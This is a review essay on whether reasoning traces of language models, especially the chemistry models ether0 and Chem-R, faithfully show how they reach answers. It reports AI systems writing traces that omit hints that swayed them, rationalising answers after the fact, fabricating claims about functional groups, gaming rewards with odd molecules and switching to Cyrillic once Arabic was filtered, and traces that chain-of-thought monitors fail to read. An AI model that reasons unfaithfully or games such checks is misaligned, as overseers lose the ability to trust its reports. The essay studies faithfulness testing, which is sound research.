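If a model has settled on its answer before it writes "wait", the doubt it expresses may not be real. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model. They used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activations.

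On MMLU-Redux, a broad test mostly of recall, the probes could often predict the final answer from the start, long before another language model could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in chemistry, biology and physics, the probes were much less accurate at first and generally improved as the reasoning progressed. Structure elucidation is probably more like GPQA-Diamond, since few models will have memorised the spectra.

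In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the rest. This roughly twofold difference suggests that expressions of doubt carry some information about the model's internal state, but it is too small to support Boppana and colleagues' claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot.

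The timing is less clear. On MMLU, R1 wrote reconsiderations about twice as often shortly after a shift in the probe's prediction, while in gpt-oss the written change tended to come first. These patterns also depended on how the researchers defined a shift and how many steps they looked ahead. In one example that fits a genuine correction well, R1 first applies Python 2 rules to a question about Python 3, then writes that the versions differ and changes its answer as the probe's prediction changes too.

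A model can also give good reasons for a change that those reasons did not cause. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models decide whether to use an external tool. Directly changing the models' activations reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the traces then often justified the new choice.

Models can correct themselves without writing the correction down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that carry out their intermediate steps in internal activations instead of words. In 32% of cases the model settled on one answer and later switched to another, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the others. The lack of a written correction is therefore weak evidence that a model never switched answers.

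### What a record of a correction would need

Suppose a model working on the C₆H₁₄N₂O problem first proposes the wrong isomer, `CNC(=O)CCCCN`. A useful record would contain that string, so software can confirm that the molecule is wrong, and a specific, true objection, such as that a CH₃ group on an amide nitrogen shouldn't appear at 1.86 ppm. The new structure should resolve the conflict, and later steps should use it. If the model writes only "wait, that's not right" before giving the correct structure, it may have noticed the conflict or just tried another isomer. The record also has to be the raw trace, not a summary.

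Even a perfect record of one correction doesn't show that a model can recognize errors, because a model that doubts everything will sometimes doubt a wrong structure. Researchers also need to know how it treats correct ones. One approach is to plant errors, as in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), where researchers put a single error into worked arithmetic and algebra problems and asked a small model to find the earliest wrong step. The model sometimes identified that step and sometimes a later one. But the question told it to look for an error, which makes the task easier than noticing one unprompted.

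A chemistry version of this test could insert the wrong isomer into some raw traces and the right structure into others, with the same surrounding wording, and let the model continue without a hint. If the model objected to both equally often, it would be objecting out of habit. Objecting mainly to the wrong isomer and pointing to the signal at 1.86 ppm would be good evidence that it can detect the error.

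## How training shapes the text of a trace

A model can pick up the habit of writing "Let me check" in training, either by imitating text full of such phrases or by earning more reward when it writes them. A model trained to write like an expert will do so whether or not it reasons like one, so its style becomes weaker evidence of expertise. The published methods for two chemistry models, ether0 and Chem-R, are detailed enough to show how much of the style their developers put in.

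### What ether0 learned to imitate

Narayanan and colleagues built ether0 from Mistral-Small-24B, an ordinary language model. They trained it on 640,730 problems in 375 tasks according to their preprint, or 577,790 problems according to the conference version. Each answer is a molecule or a reaction, which software can check. For properties that software can't predict well, such as scent, the problems are multiple choice.

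| Stage | What the model learned from | How the researchers selected the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 14,021 traces written by DeepSeek R1 and then shortened | A language model removed a few poor ones |
| Reinforcement learning in seven specialist models | Rewards for format and correct answers | No selection |
| Merging the specialists into one model | 186,010 of the specialists' outputs, plus the first 14,021 traces | A language model judged quality, and a program searched for other scripts |
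| Reinforcement learning on all tasks | Rewards for format and correct answers | No selection |

In the imitation stage, ether0 learned its writing style from R1's traces. The researchers gave R1 some of the problems and kept a trace if it ended in a valid answer string and another model judged the reasoning complete and relevant. They did not require the answer to be correct, because R1 was right less than 1% of the time on many tasks. For those tasks, ether0 must have learned to write like a careful chemist largely from traces with wrong answers.

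R1's traces were too long for efficient training, so the researchers had the Mistral model shorten them. They told it to keep checks ("Let me check..."), changes of approach ("Let's try another approach..."), subgoals and passages that work backwards from the goal. These passages most remind a reader of a person solving a problem, and ether0 was trained to imitate them before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's readable style also came partly from training on selected examples.

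A model could learn to answer without imitation. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model on retrosynthesis (working out how to make a target molecule) by reinforcement learning alone. It got no answers right at first but gradually began to find some correct ones.

The specialists' reward was the format score times the accuracy score, so it did not depend on whether the reasoning was true. One specialist could earn half the full reward for a molecule that had the right formula but failed another requirement.

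### Arabic, then Cyrillic

A language model judged the traces and rated nearly all of those written just after the imitation stage "GREAT". As the specialist models' answers improved, their traces got worse, especially on naming, solubility and retrosynthesis problems. The traces came to include invented chemicals, text jumbled with brackets, off-topic passages, and characters from Arabic and other scripts.

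They therefore filtered the specialists' outputs before merging them. The judge, GPT-4.1, checked for typos, foreign characters, nonsense formatting and irrelevant reasoning. It was instructed not to assess scientific claims or compare SMILES strings in the trace with the answer, so a trace could contradict its answer and still get the top rating.

The researchers tested the filter by running the last two stages with and without it. Reasoning from the filtered run got slightly better ratings, and human reviewers preferred it. The filtered run also scored a few percentage points higher on the test problems, so making the text more readable didn't reduce accuracy here. But once the filter had removed Arabic characters, the model began using Cyrillic ones in the next round of reinforcement learning. The researchers then added a program that rejected more than two dozen scripts and character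 sets.

Training for correct answers also produced odd molecules. Under earlier versions of the reward, the model used peroxides to reach the required number of oxygen atoms, and later it used too many nitro groups. The researchers could discourage this because software can find a nitro group in an answer. They had no comparable check on the chemistry in the traces, so the filter could make the text readable but couldn't ensure that the chemistry was correct.

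### Where reasoning helped

To test whether the reasoning text helped, Narayanan and colleagues trained another model on the same merged data with the thoughts removed. The model that wrote its reasoning did better on most tasks. The researchers also used Llama-3.3-70B to count four behaviours in the traces as training progressed: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working from the desired result to what would produce it).

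| Tasks | Behaviour counts during training | Length of output | Benefit from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a molecule with a given formula or functional groups | Rise | Rises | Marked |
| Convert a name to SMILES, predict a reaction | Change little | Rises | Modest |
| Change a molecule's solubility, complete a SMILES string | Change little | Changes little | Unclear |

This is the best evidence that ether0's style isn't merely inherited from its starting examples. Those examples covered every type of problem, but the behaviours became more common mainly where reasoning helped most. Longer traces alone can't explain the rise, since the traces for naming and reactions also grew longer without showing many more of these behaviours. The pattern also makes chemical sense, because a model that has to match a formula can count the atoms in its candidate molecule and try again, but it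 may have no equally simple check when predicting a reaction.

But counting verifications doesn't show that the checks were correct or that the model used them. Comparing the two models doesn't settle this either, because removing the thoughts removed the checks, the intermediate structures and the extra computation together. Training a third model on traces without the checks, and a fourth on irrelevant text of the same length, would help to separate their effects.

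### "Quercetin-C"

Narayanan and colleagues chose to annotate a trace in which ether0 identifies azaleatin, a yellow plant pigment. Problems of this type give the model a molecular formula and some information about the organism that makes the compound, but no spectra. The researchers say that the trace shows exploration, backtracking and verification, and that o3, R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 all failed to solve the problem.

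Azaleatin is quercetin, a very common plant pigment, with one extra methyl group. The model appears not to have learned the name azaleatin and writes "Quercetin-C" instead. The label may come from SMILES, where one more `C` can mean one more methyl group.

| | Quercetin | Azaleatin |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | C₁₅H₁₀O₇ | C₁₆H₁₂O₇ |
| OH groups | 5 | 4 |
| OCH₃ groups | 0 | 1 |

The invented name is hard to judge. The paper's appendix lists made-up chemicals among the flaws that the filter should remove, but its main text presents this one as a new word that helped to solve the problem. A chemist could understand the name, and chemists also give unknown compounds provisional labels in their notebooks. However, the name doesn't identify the molecule, because quercetin has five OH groups and methylating any one of them gives a different compound with the same formula, C₁₆H₁₂O₇. The model needed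 another way to track the methyl group's position, such as a SMILES string.

The other models' failure is weak evidence about the quality of ether0's reasoning, because ether0 had far more training on this task, with 74,164 problems of this type in its training data. The researchers also count an answer as correct if its similarity to the true structure is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it need not be the exact molecule.

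### Chem-R's protocol

In *Chem-R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model that reasons like a chemist. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on a large set of chemistry questions and answers without reasoning. They then taught it to follow a written protocol, and finally used reinforcement learning that rewarded only its answers.

No chemist wrote the protocol. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, attempted problems of each type several times, and the researchers gave it samples of its correct and incorrect attempts. It turned the correct ones into a list of steps and the incorrect ones into warnings attached to those steps. For naming a molecule, the steps are:

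1. Work out the structure from the SMILES string.
2. Find the main chain or ring.
3. Number it and name the attached groups.
4. Assemble the name.

The larger model then wrote the traces used to train Chem-R. For each question it received the protocol, the correct answer and, in most cases, a list of functional groups. Its instructions were never to mention the given answer and to write "as if you are deducing the answer from scratch". Chem-R therefore learned from explanations that were presented as deductions but written by a model that already had the answer. The filter for ether0's starting traces, by contrast, was meant to reject reasoning that assumed its answer.

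The prompt for predicting whether a compound inhibits HIV also gave the larger model the result of the activity test that determines the correct label, and required the model to cite it in its reasoning. Unless the questions given to Chem-R include that result, such traces could teach Chem-R to cite a test result it hasn't been given.

Wang and colleagues checked that each trace supported its answer. They removed the answer, had a model produce it again from the reasoning, and kept the trace only if the two answers matched. A match shows that the trace contains enough to reach the answer, but a trace that ends with the final SMILES string would pass even if every earlier step were false.

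### How much the protocol contributed

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Chem-R without some of the stages:

| Task | Test questions | Full Chem-R | Without the protocol stage | Questions and answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting names and SMILES | 200 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Predicting properties | 500 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Designing a molecule from a description | 3,300 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
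| Predicting high or low yield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Selecting reagents | 300 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Predicting reaction products | 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Retrosynthesis | 100 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

On two other tasks, the three versions differed by at most 0.01. The score of 0.11 on a yes-or-no question about yield is far below chance, so the version that got it probably failed to give usable answers.

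The researchers conclude that all three stages are essential. For the protocol stage, their results support this only on reagent selection, where the gain of 0.10 is larger than chance would easily explain. The protocol helped more before the final reinforcement learning, when leaving it out lowered the retrosynthesis score from 0.28 to 0.20. Withholding the correct answers from the larger model did much more damage, lowering the score for predicting reaction products from 0.69 to 0.13.

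On most of these tasks, a model can match Chem-R's accuracy without learning to write like a chemist. Chem-R may still use its traces when it writes them, but its scores are not evidence that the protocol produced its answers.

### Two sets of expert ratings

Experts have rated the reasoning of both models. For ether0, Narayanan and colleagues recruited three organic chemists and a chemical engineer with PhDs, and a doctoral candidate in organic chemistry. Each read 15 traces and rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

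- The trace contains no contrived or performative reasoning.
- The model reached its answer only through the trace, without sudden leaps.
- The trace shows non-linear reasoning, self-reflection or backtracking.

The researchers report that the experts judged the reasoning generally coherent, and that it proceeds logically from question to answer. Although a reader can spot a leap in the text, the text doesn't show whether the model used it to reach the answer. Traces also get credit under the statement about backtracking, which the researchers had told the Mistral model to preserve. None of the statements is about whether the chemistry is true.

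Wang and colleagues asked chemists with PhDs to rate 50 randomly sampled responses from Chem-R and three other models, without knowing which model had written them. The scale in their rubric runs from 0 to 5:

| Model | Chemical soundness | Logical coherence | Complete steps | Justified conclusion | Clarity | Expert insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chem-R | 4.75 | 4.85 | 4.20 | 4.28 | 4.65 | 4.55 |
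| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.85 | 4.10 | 4.55 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| ether0 | 2.15 | 2.35 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.55 | 1.85 |

These low marks for ether0 are hard to reconcile with its developers' favourable report. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since Chem-R's benchmarks include some that ether0 wasn't trained for, such as predicting yields. Training had also removed much of ether0's general ability to follow instructions. The traces it first learned from had been shortened, which probably lowered its marks for completeness.

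Chem-R's high marks are also hard to interpret. The models' names were hidden, but graders could still have recognized Chem-R by its four-step structure. Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that their model's style is distinctive. The rubric rewards complete steps in a logical order, which the protocol taught the model to write. It also covers soundness, where Chem-R scored 4.75. Yet *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) checked Chem-R's traces with software and found that about 22% of the functional groups and similar features claimed in them were fabricated. The two studies used different samples, but the gap is large enough to suggest that even chemists can miss false statements in fluent, orderly text.

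### Same answers, same reward

One might hope that reinforcement learning would remove false statements from traces. Li and colleagues give a short formal argument that a reward for answers alone provides no guarantee of this. Let a policy $\pi$ be the probabilities with which a model writes each trace $T$ and answer $A$ to a question $x$. If the reward $r$ depends only on the answer, the expected reward is

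$$J(\pi) = \sum_{T,A} \pi(T, A \mid x)\, r(A) = \sum_{A} \pi(A \mid x)\, r(A)$$

The sum no longer contains the trace, so two policies that give each answer with the same probability earn the same expected reward, however different their traces are.

Take the click reaction, in which o3-mini named the wrong alkyne and still gave the right product. Suppose that two policies both copy the side chain from the question, but one always names the alkyne correctly in its trace and the other never does:

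| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the trace | 4-chlorobut-1-yne (true) | 3-chlorobut-1-yne (false) |
| Probability of the right product | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of one particular wrong product | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward for the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected reward with 0.5 added for a true name | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Only the reward in the last row favours the true name. Li and colleagues later trained Chem-R with a reward that also depends on what the trace claims. Earlier training that rewarded only answers had hardly changed its rate of fabricated claims, which went from 22.1% to 22.6%.

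In practice, training does depend slightly on the text of the trace. Ether0 and Chem-R were both trained with a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally an earlier version of the same model. This penalty favours text that resembles the reference model's, whether the text is true or false, so it may preserve an expert-like style that the model learned by imitation.

Rewarding a model for its answers doesn't require a readable trace. *LatentChem* (2026) describes a chemistry model that can carry out reasoning steps in its internal activations. The last stage of the model's training uses a reward and doesn't supervise any written reasoning.

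### But useful traces are selected

One objection is that the two policies are artificial. If a trace helps a model reach the right answer, models that write better traces will usually give better answers and receive more reward. ether0's results partly support this, since its checking and backtracking increased most on tasks where reasoning helped.

The same mathematics shows how far the objection goes. Suppose that a share $g$ of a model's traces contain only grounded statements, and that these traces lead to a right answer with probability $p_G$. The rest lead to a right answer with probability $p_F$. The average reward is $g\,p_G + (1-g)\,p_F$, and grounded traces beat that average by

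$$p_G - \big[g\,p_G + (1-g)\,p_F\big] = (1-g)(p_G - p_F)$$

Training therefore favours grounded traces only if they succeed more often than the others. Suppose a model must propose a molecule with the formula C₄H₅Cl, and half of its traces count the atoms correctly. If those traces succeed 70% of the time and the others 20%, their advantage over the average is 0.25, and training will make them more common. In the click reaction, $p_G$ and $p_F$ are both 0.8, so the advantage is zero and the wrong name can persist indefinitely.

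Training could even favor false traces, because they might be longer and give the model more computation, or might contain a mistaken rule that happens to work on the training problems. Training also selects whole traces, so it can reinforce a false sentence that appears alongside a useful partial structure. This may have happened in Chem-R, since Li and colleagues found that altering its SMILES drafts changed more answers than altering its statements about functional groups.

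Reinforcement learning can only select from traces that the model produces. A model trained to imitate thousands of chemist-like traces will mostly produce variations on that style. Phrases such as "Let me check" may appear in successful traces because they help, or because they appear in nearly all of the model's attempts.

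## What a faithful trace is, and how faithfulness is tested

Because training can reward a right answer regardless of the text before it, researchers have to test whether that text describes how the model reached the answer. Most start from the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation.

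They illustrate this with an imaginary system that explains a model's decisions by highlighting words in its input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because they could trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Likewise, if a chemist notices that tidy traces usually come with correct structures, the traces may help the chemist judge the answers without showing how the model reached them.

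Plausibility may still be some evidence of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), GPT-4o's plausibility ratings correlated positively with a measure of faithfulness, but the sample was small and the researchers urge caution. An average correlation also doesn't help much in judging whether a particular trace is faithful.

### Accuracy, completeness and causal dependence

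Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation always simplifies the computation it explains, so a determined critic will find an input where the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or type of input.

It helps to assess three properties of a reasoning trace separately. A trace is accurate if the steps it describes took place in the computation. It is complete if it includes every major influence on the answer. The answer causally depends on the trace if changing the trace would change the answer.

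Suppose a model names `C#CCCCl` correctly, and its trace describes counting the carbons and numbering the chain. If the model recalled the name from its training data instead, the trace is inaccurate. If it did count the carbons, but chose the numbering because the user had mentioned "the 4-chloro compound", the trace is accurate but incomplete. If the model would give the same name with the derivation deleted, the answer doesn't depend on the trace.

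A trace can have one of these properties without the other. A model might work out the name internally and then write an accurate account that has no effect on the answer, like a student who writes up a solution she found in her head. A model might also rely heavily on a trace that describes its computation badly.

### Two rings in the summary, six in the answer

One excerpt in ChemIQ shows how hard it is to judge these properties from a trace summary. Runcie and colleagues asked o3-mini how many rings this molecule has:

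`s1c2n(cc1)cc(n2)C(N1C(c2ccccn2)c2c(CC1)c1ccccc1[nH]2)=O`

In SMILES, a ring digit can be reused once its pair is complete. The string contains the digits 1 and 2 six times each, which makes six pairs and therefore six rings.

In the summary, the model is right to look at the digits but counts "only two unique rings", ring 1 and ring 2. It then correctly writes that the digit 1 refers to different rings in different places, and that it needs to track each digit carefully. The printed text ends there, without a new total, but the model's answer, 6, was correct.

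The raw trace may contain the count. At this setting, o3-mini wrote about 8,300 tokens per ring-counting question, and the summary has about 200 words, so the summariser must have left out much of the trace. It could also have introduced the mistake about two rings.

But the model may never have written the count. GPT-4o answered 46% of the ring-counting questions correctly using only two output tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, on its smallest budget, also got 46% right while writing about 90 tokens per question. Models can evidently get many of these answers with little or no written work, perhaps some by guessing. A lucky guess is less likely here, because six was the largest number of rings in the set.

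The raw trace is long, so it seems more likely than not to contain the missing count, but the summary would look the same either way. If the count is there, the raw trace may be a good account of the computation, and only the summary is incomplete. If it isn't, the raw trace is incomplete too, and the answer may not depend on the trace. DeepSeek R1 would be a better model for testing this, because its raw traces are available and it got 94% of the ring-counting questions right. Researchers could cut off a trace before it gives a total and see whether R1 still answers correctly.

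### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness adds something to the question that is likely to sway the answer, then checks whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in 2025. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), early work found that such additions could lower accuracy considerably, and that models often wrote explanations justifying the wrong answers.

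Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test with three small models. They recorded a model's normal answer to a multiple-choice question, then picked one of the other options at random and told the model that a Stanford professor thought it was right. In other versions, they put the hint in the question's metadata or marked the suggested option with black squares. They looked only at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. Chance couldn't have caused the switch, because the model always chose its most probable next token.

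At least 80% of the traces in these cases did not acknowledge the hint, whatever the model, question set or type of hint. For the metadata and black-square hints, the figure was close to 100%. A language model labelled each trace as mentioning the hint or not, and its labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the overall result is clear.

This test finds one kind of omission well, but it doesn't show whether the model carried out the steps that a trace describes. Zaman and Srivastava therefore argue that many of these traces are incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, and they offer two kinds of evidence.

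They first applied other tests to the traces that had failed. When they replaced the whole trace with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. They count these traces as faithful. But a changed answer shows only that the answer depended causally on the trace. The trace could still have described the computation wrongly.

They also generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces leading to the hinted answer would mention the hint. With 16 traces, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B when the hint came from the professor. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and extra traces hardly raised the chance when the hint came from metadata or black squares.

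A figure of 0.9 sounds reassuring but requires very little of each trace. If every trace had a probability $q$ of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 traces would be

$$1 - (1 - q)^{16}$$

This is already about 0.89 when $q$ is 0.13. A reader with a single trace would then see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The experiment shows that the model can report the hint, but it doesn't make the traces that omit it any more informative.

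### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Researchers can plant hints to test what a trace leaves out, and they can change the trace itself to test whether the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model in four ways. They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the trace, or replaced it with rows of dots.

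In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model arrived at 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so its answer clearly depended on the trace.

On other tasks, it mostly didn't. The table shows five of the researchers' eight tasks. The last two columns give roughly the average chance that a cut or a mistake changed the answer, over all the places where they introduced one.

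| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Cutting changes the answer | A mistake changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

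The results for logic questions show why accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model relies on its trace. The trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made almost as many answers wrong as it corrected.

Rewording the trace made little difference, which is evidence against the wording carrying hidden information. The rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra tokens alone didn't help this model.

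An unchanged answer is hard to interpret in these tests, because the model may have ignored the trace or may have used it and corrected the planted mistake. Even if a model can reach the answer without a trace, the trace it writes can still accurately explain why that answer is right, and Lanham and colleagues accept that such a trace may be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stay the same with and without a trace mostly when the model's belief about the question is already strong, while unfaithful traces are more common when its belief is weak. If that holds generally, an unchanged answer is a poor sign of unfaithfulness.

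These traces were also short, averaging four sentences. At its highest setting, o3-mini wrote about 19,000 tokens per ChemIQ question. A model may state the same fact many times in a trace that long, so changing one instance could have no effect even if the answer depends on that fact.

### Asking the question both ways round

Planted hints and edited traces are artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, instead looked for unfaithful traces in answers to ordinary questions. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, then swapped the two things and asked again, so that exactly one of the answers should be yes.

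In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its printed trace correctly placed the river in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and the printed trace gave a different reason, that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but a model that consistently followed either one wouldn't produce both.

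The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and its errors fitted a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
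| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small reasoning budget | 0.04% |

The last figure represents only two pairs. But when the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about three quarters of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria, so even the low rates are not due to chance alone.

Arcuschin and colleagues discuss another possible explanation, that the wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls. A model might recall one release date for a film in one version of the question and a different date in the other. If it based each answer on the dates it recalled, both traces could be accurate accounts of its reasoning, even though the recalled dates were inconsistent. The researchers think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the model's lean towards yes or no in its activations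 before the reasoning began.

The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but passing this test proves little, because a model that answers correctly will be consistent however it describes its reasoning. The researchers call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the internal computation. Chemists could easily adapt the test, for example by asking whether one compound is more acidic than another and then reversing the question.

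### Resampling a sentence

Researchers can underestimate how much the early steps of a trace matter when they cut it off and force an immediate answer. A plan may reliably lead to the right answer later without affecting the model's immediate answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model continue instead.

For each sentence in a trace, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else. Among the latter, they used only those in which the replacement had a different meaning. The importance of a sentence $S$ is the difference between the two distributions of final answers $A$:

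$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\|\, p(A \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 90% of the time with the sentence. If the model is right 40% of the time without the sentence, the sentence has an importance of about 0.75. If the model is right 88% of the time without it, the importance is only about 0.002.

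The researchers studied 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 produced on ten difficult mathematics problems. When they forced the model to answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. When they let it continue, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that reversed an earlier step, mattered more. This is probably because the model usually carries out the calculation anyway once it has chosen a method. Zhao and colleagues also forced an immediate answer, so some steps they called decorative may matter more than their scores indicate.

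A sentence can be important without accurately describing what the model does. If a model writes that it will "use the HMBC data" and then does something else, the sentence may still change the answer by leading to a longer trace. The test can also miss an important fact that the model keeps restating, because removing one mention leaves the others. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so their results may not apply to problems that it nearly always solves.

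### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine its computation directly. Bogdan and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. The two methods seem to measure related things, but neither can replace the other. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that didn't occur in training, so its behaviour may be partly an artefact of the intervention.

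Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which turns the activations in a model's middle layers into the words they most resemble. It can reveal concepts related to a hint even when they don't appear in the trace. Because a concept can be present in the activations without affecting the answer, they also used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the hint's effect passes through the trace and how much goes directly from the question to the answer. Some of the effect passed through traces with no mention of the hint.

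Such a trace helped to produce the answer, so it isn't a rationalisation that the model added afterwards. But a reader couldn't learn from it that the hint had changed the answer.

Different tests can thus give different results for the same trace, so a claim that a model's traces are "70% faithful" means little unless the test is named. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all the tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and calls the measurement of faithfulness "an open validation problem".

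### Do hard problems force the reasoning into the text?

The trace of a hard problem may have to reveal the model's reasoning, even if the trace of an easy one may play no part in reaching the answer. If a problem needs more successive steps than fit into one pass through the network, the model has to write something down and continue from there.

According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the earlier failures occurred because the models didn't need a trace to reach the answer, so they could settle on it internally and rationalise it afterwards. When a trace was necessary, Emmons and colleagues found that monitors could read the relevant reasoning from it almost perfectly.

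The argument has some force for chemistry. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of ChemIQ's 50 larger NMR problems on its smallest reasoning budget and ten on its largest. It probably needed a long trace to solve those ten. The argument is weaker for ring counting, where the model got nearly half the answers right on the smallest budget.

Bürger and colleagues object that a trace can be necessary for the answer without being necessary for everything that influences it. They distinguish four levels of necessity, which they illustrate with a model that diagnoses patients:

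| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values, but can take the patient's age into account in a single pass afterwards |
| 2 | Processing the influence in question | The patient's age subtly affects the steps in the trace and can't simply be added at the end |
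| 3 | A run of consecutive passes devoted mainly to that influence | The model has to reason at length about the patient's age |

They then tested whether models mention what influences them at levels 1 and 2. One task was to choose among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and compared how often the model made the correct diagnosis. If $p_1$ is that rate with the fact and $p_0$ the rate without it, then at least this share of the correct answers depended on the fact:

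$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose a model is right in 50% of its traces when the case mentions the patient's sex, and in 40% when it doesn't. Then $R$ is 0.2, so at least a fifth of its correct traces should show that the patient's sex influenced the answer. If only 1% do, the trace distribution scores 0.01/0.2, or 0.05, where 1 would be a pass.

For level 1, the researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, so it couldn't have chosen the answer first and rationalised it later. In Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either in the reasoning. A second medical task, with 48 possible conditions, gave similar results for age and sex.

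Another language model judged the traces, but its labels matched human labels about 93–95% of the time. The researchers also checked ten traces by hand for each type of failure and agreed with every label.

To test for level 2, they took traces that the model had written without the fact and found the point where it settled on an answer. Then they added the fact to the question while holding the trace and its internal state fixed. If the model could take the fact into account at the end, adding it this way should have had nearly the full effect, but it had about 7% of that effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. So both facts worked mainly by changing the trace, although the trace didn't mention their influence.

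These percentages don't apply to diagnoses in general, because the researchers looked only at cases where removing the fact lowered the success rate by more than eight percentage points. The models they tested had at most 31 billion parameters. A model could also pass by claiming that every fact had influenced it. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a necessary trace must reveal whatever influenced the answer.

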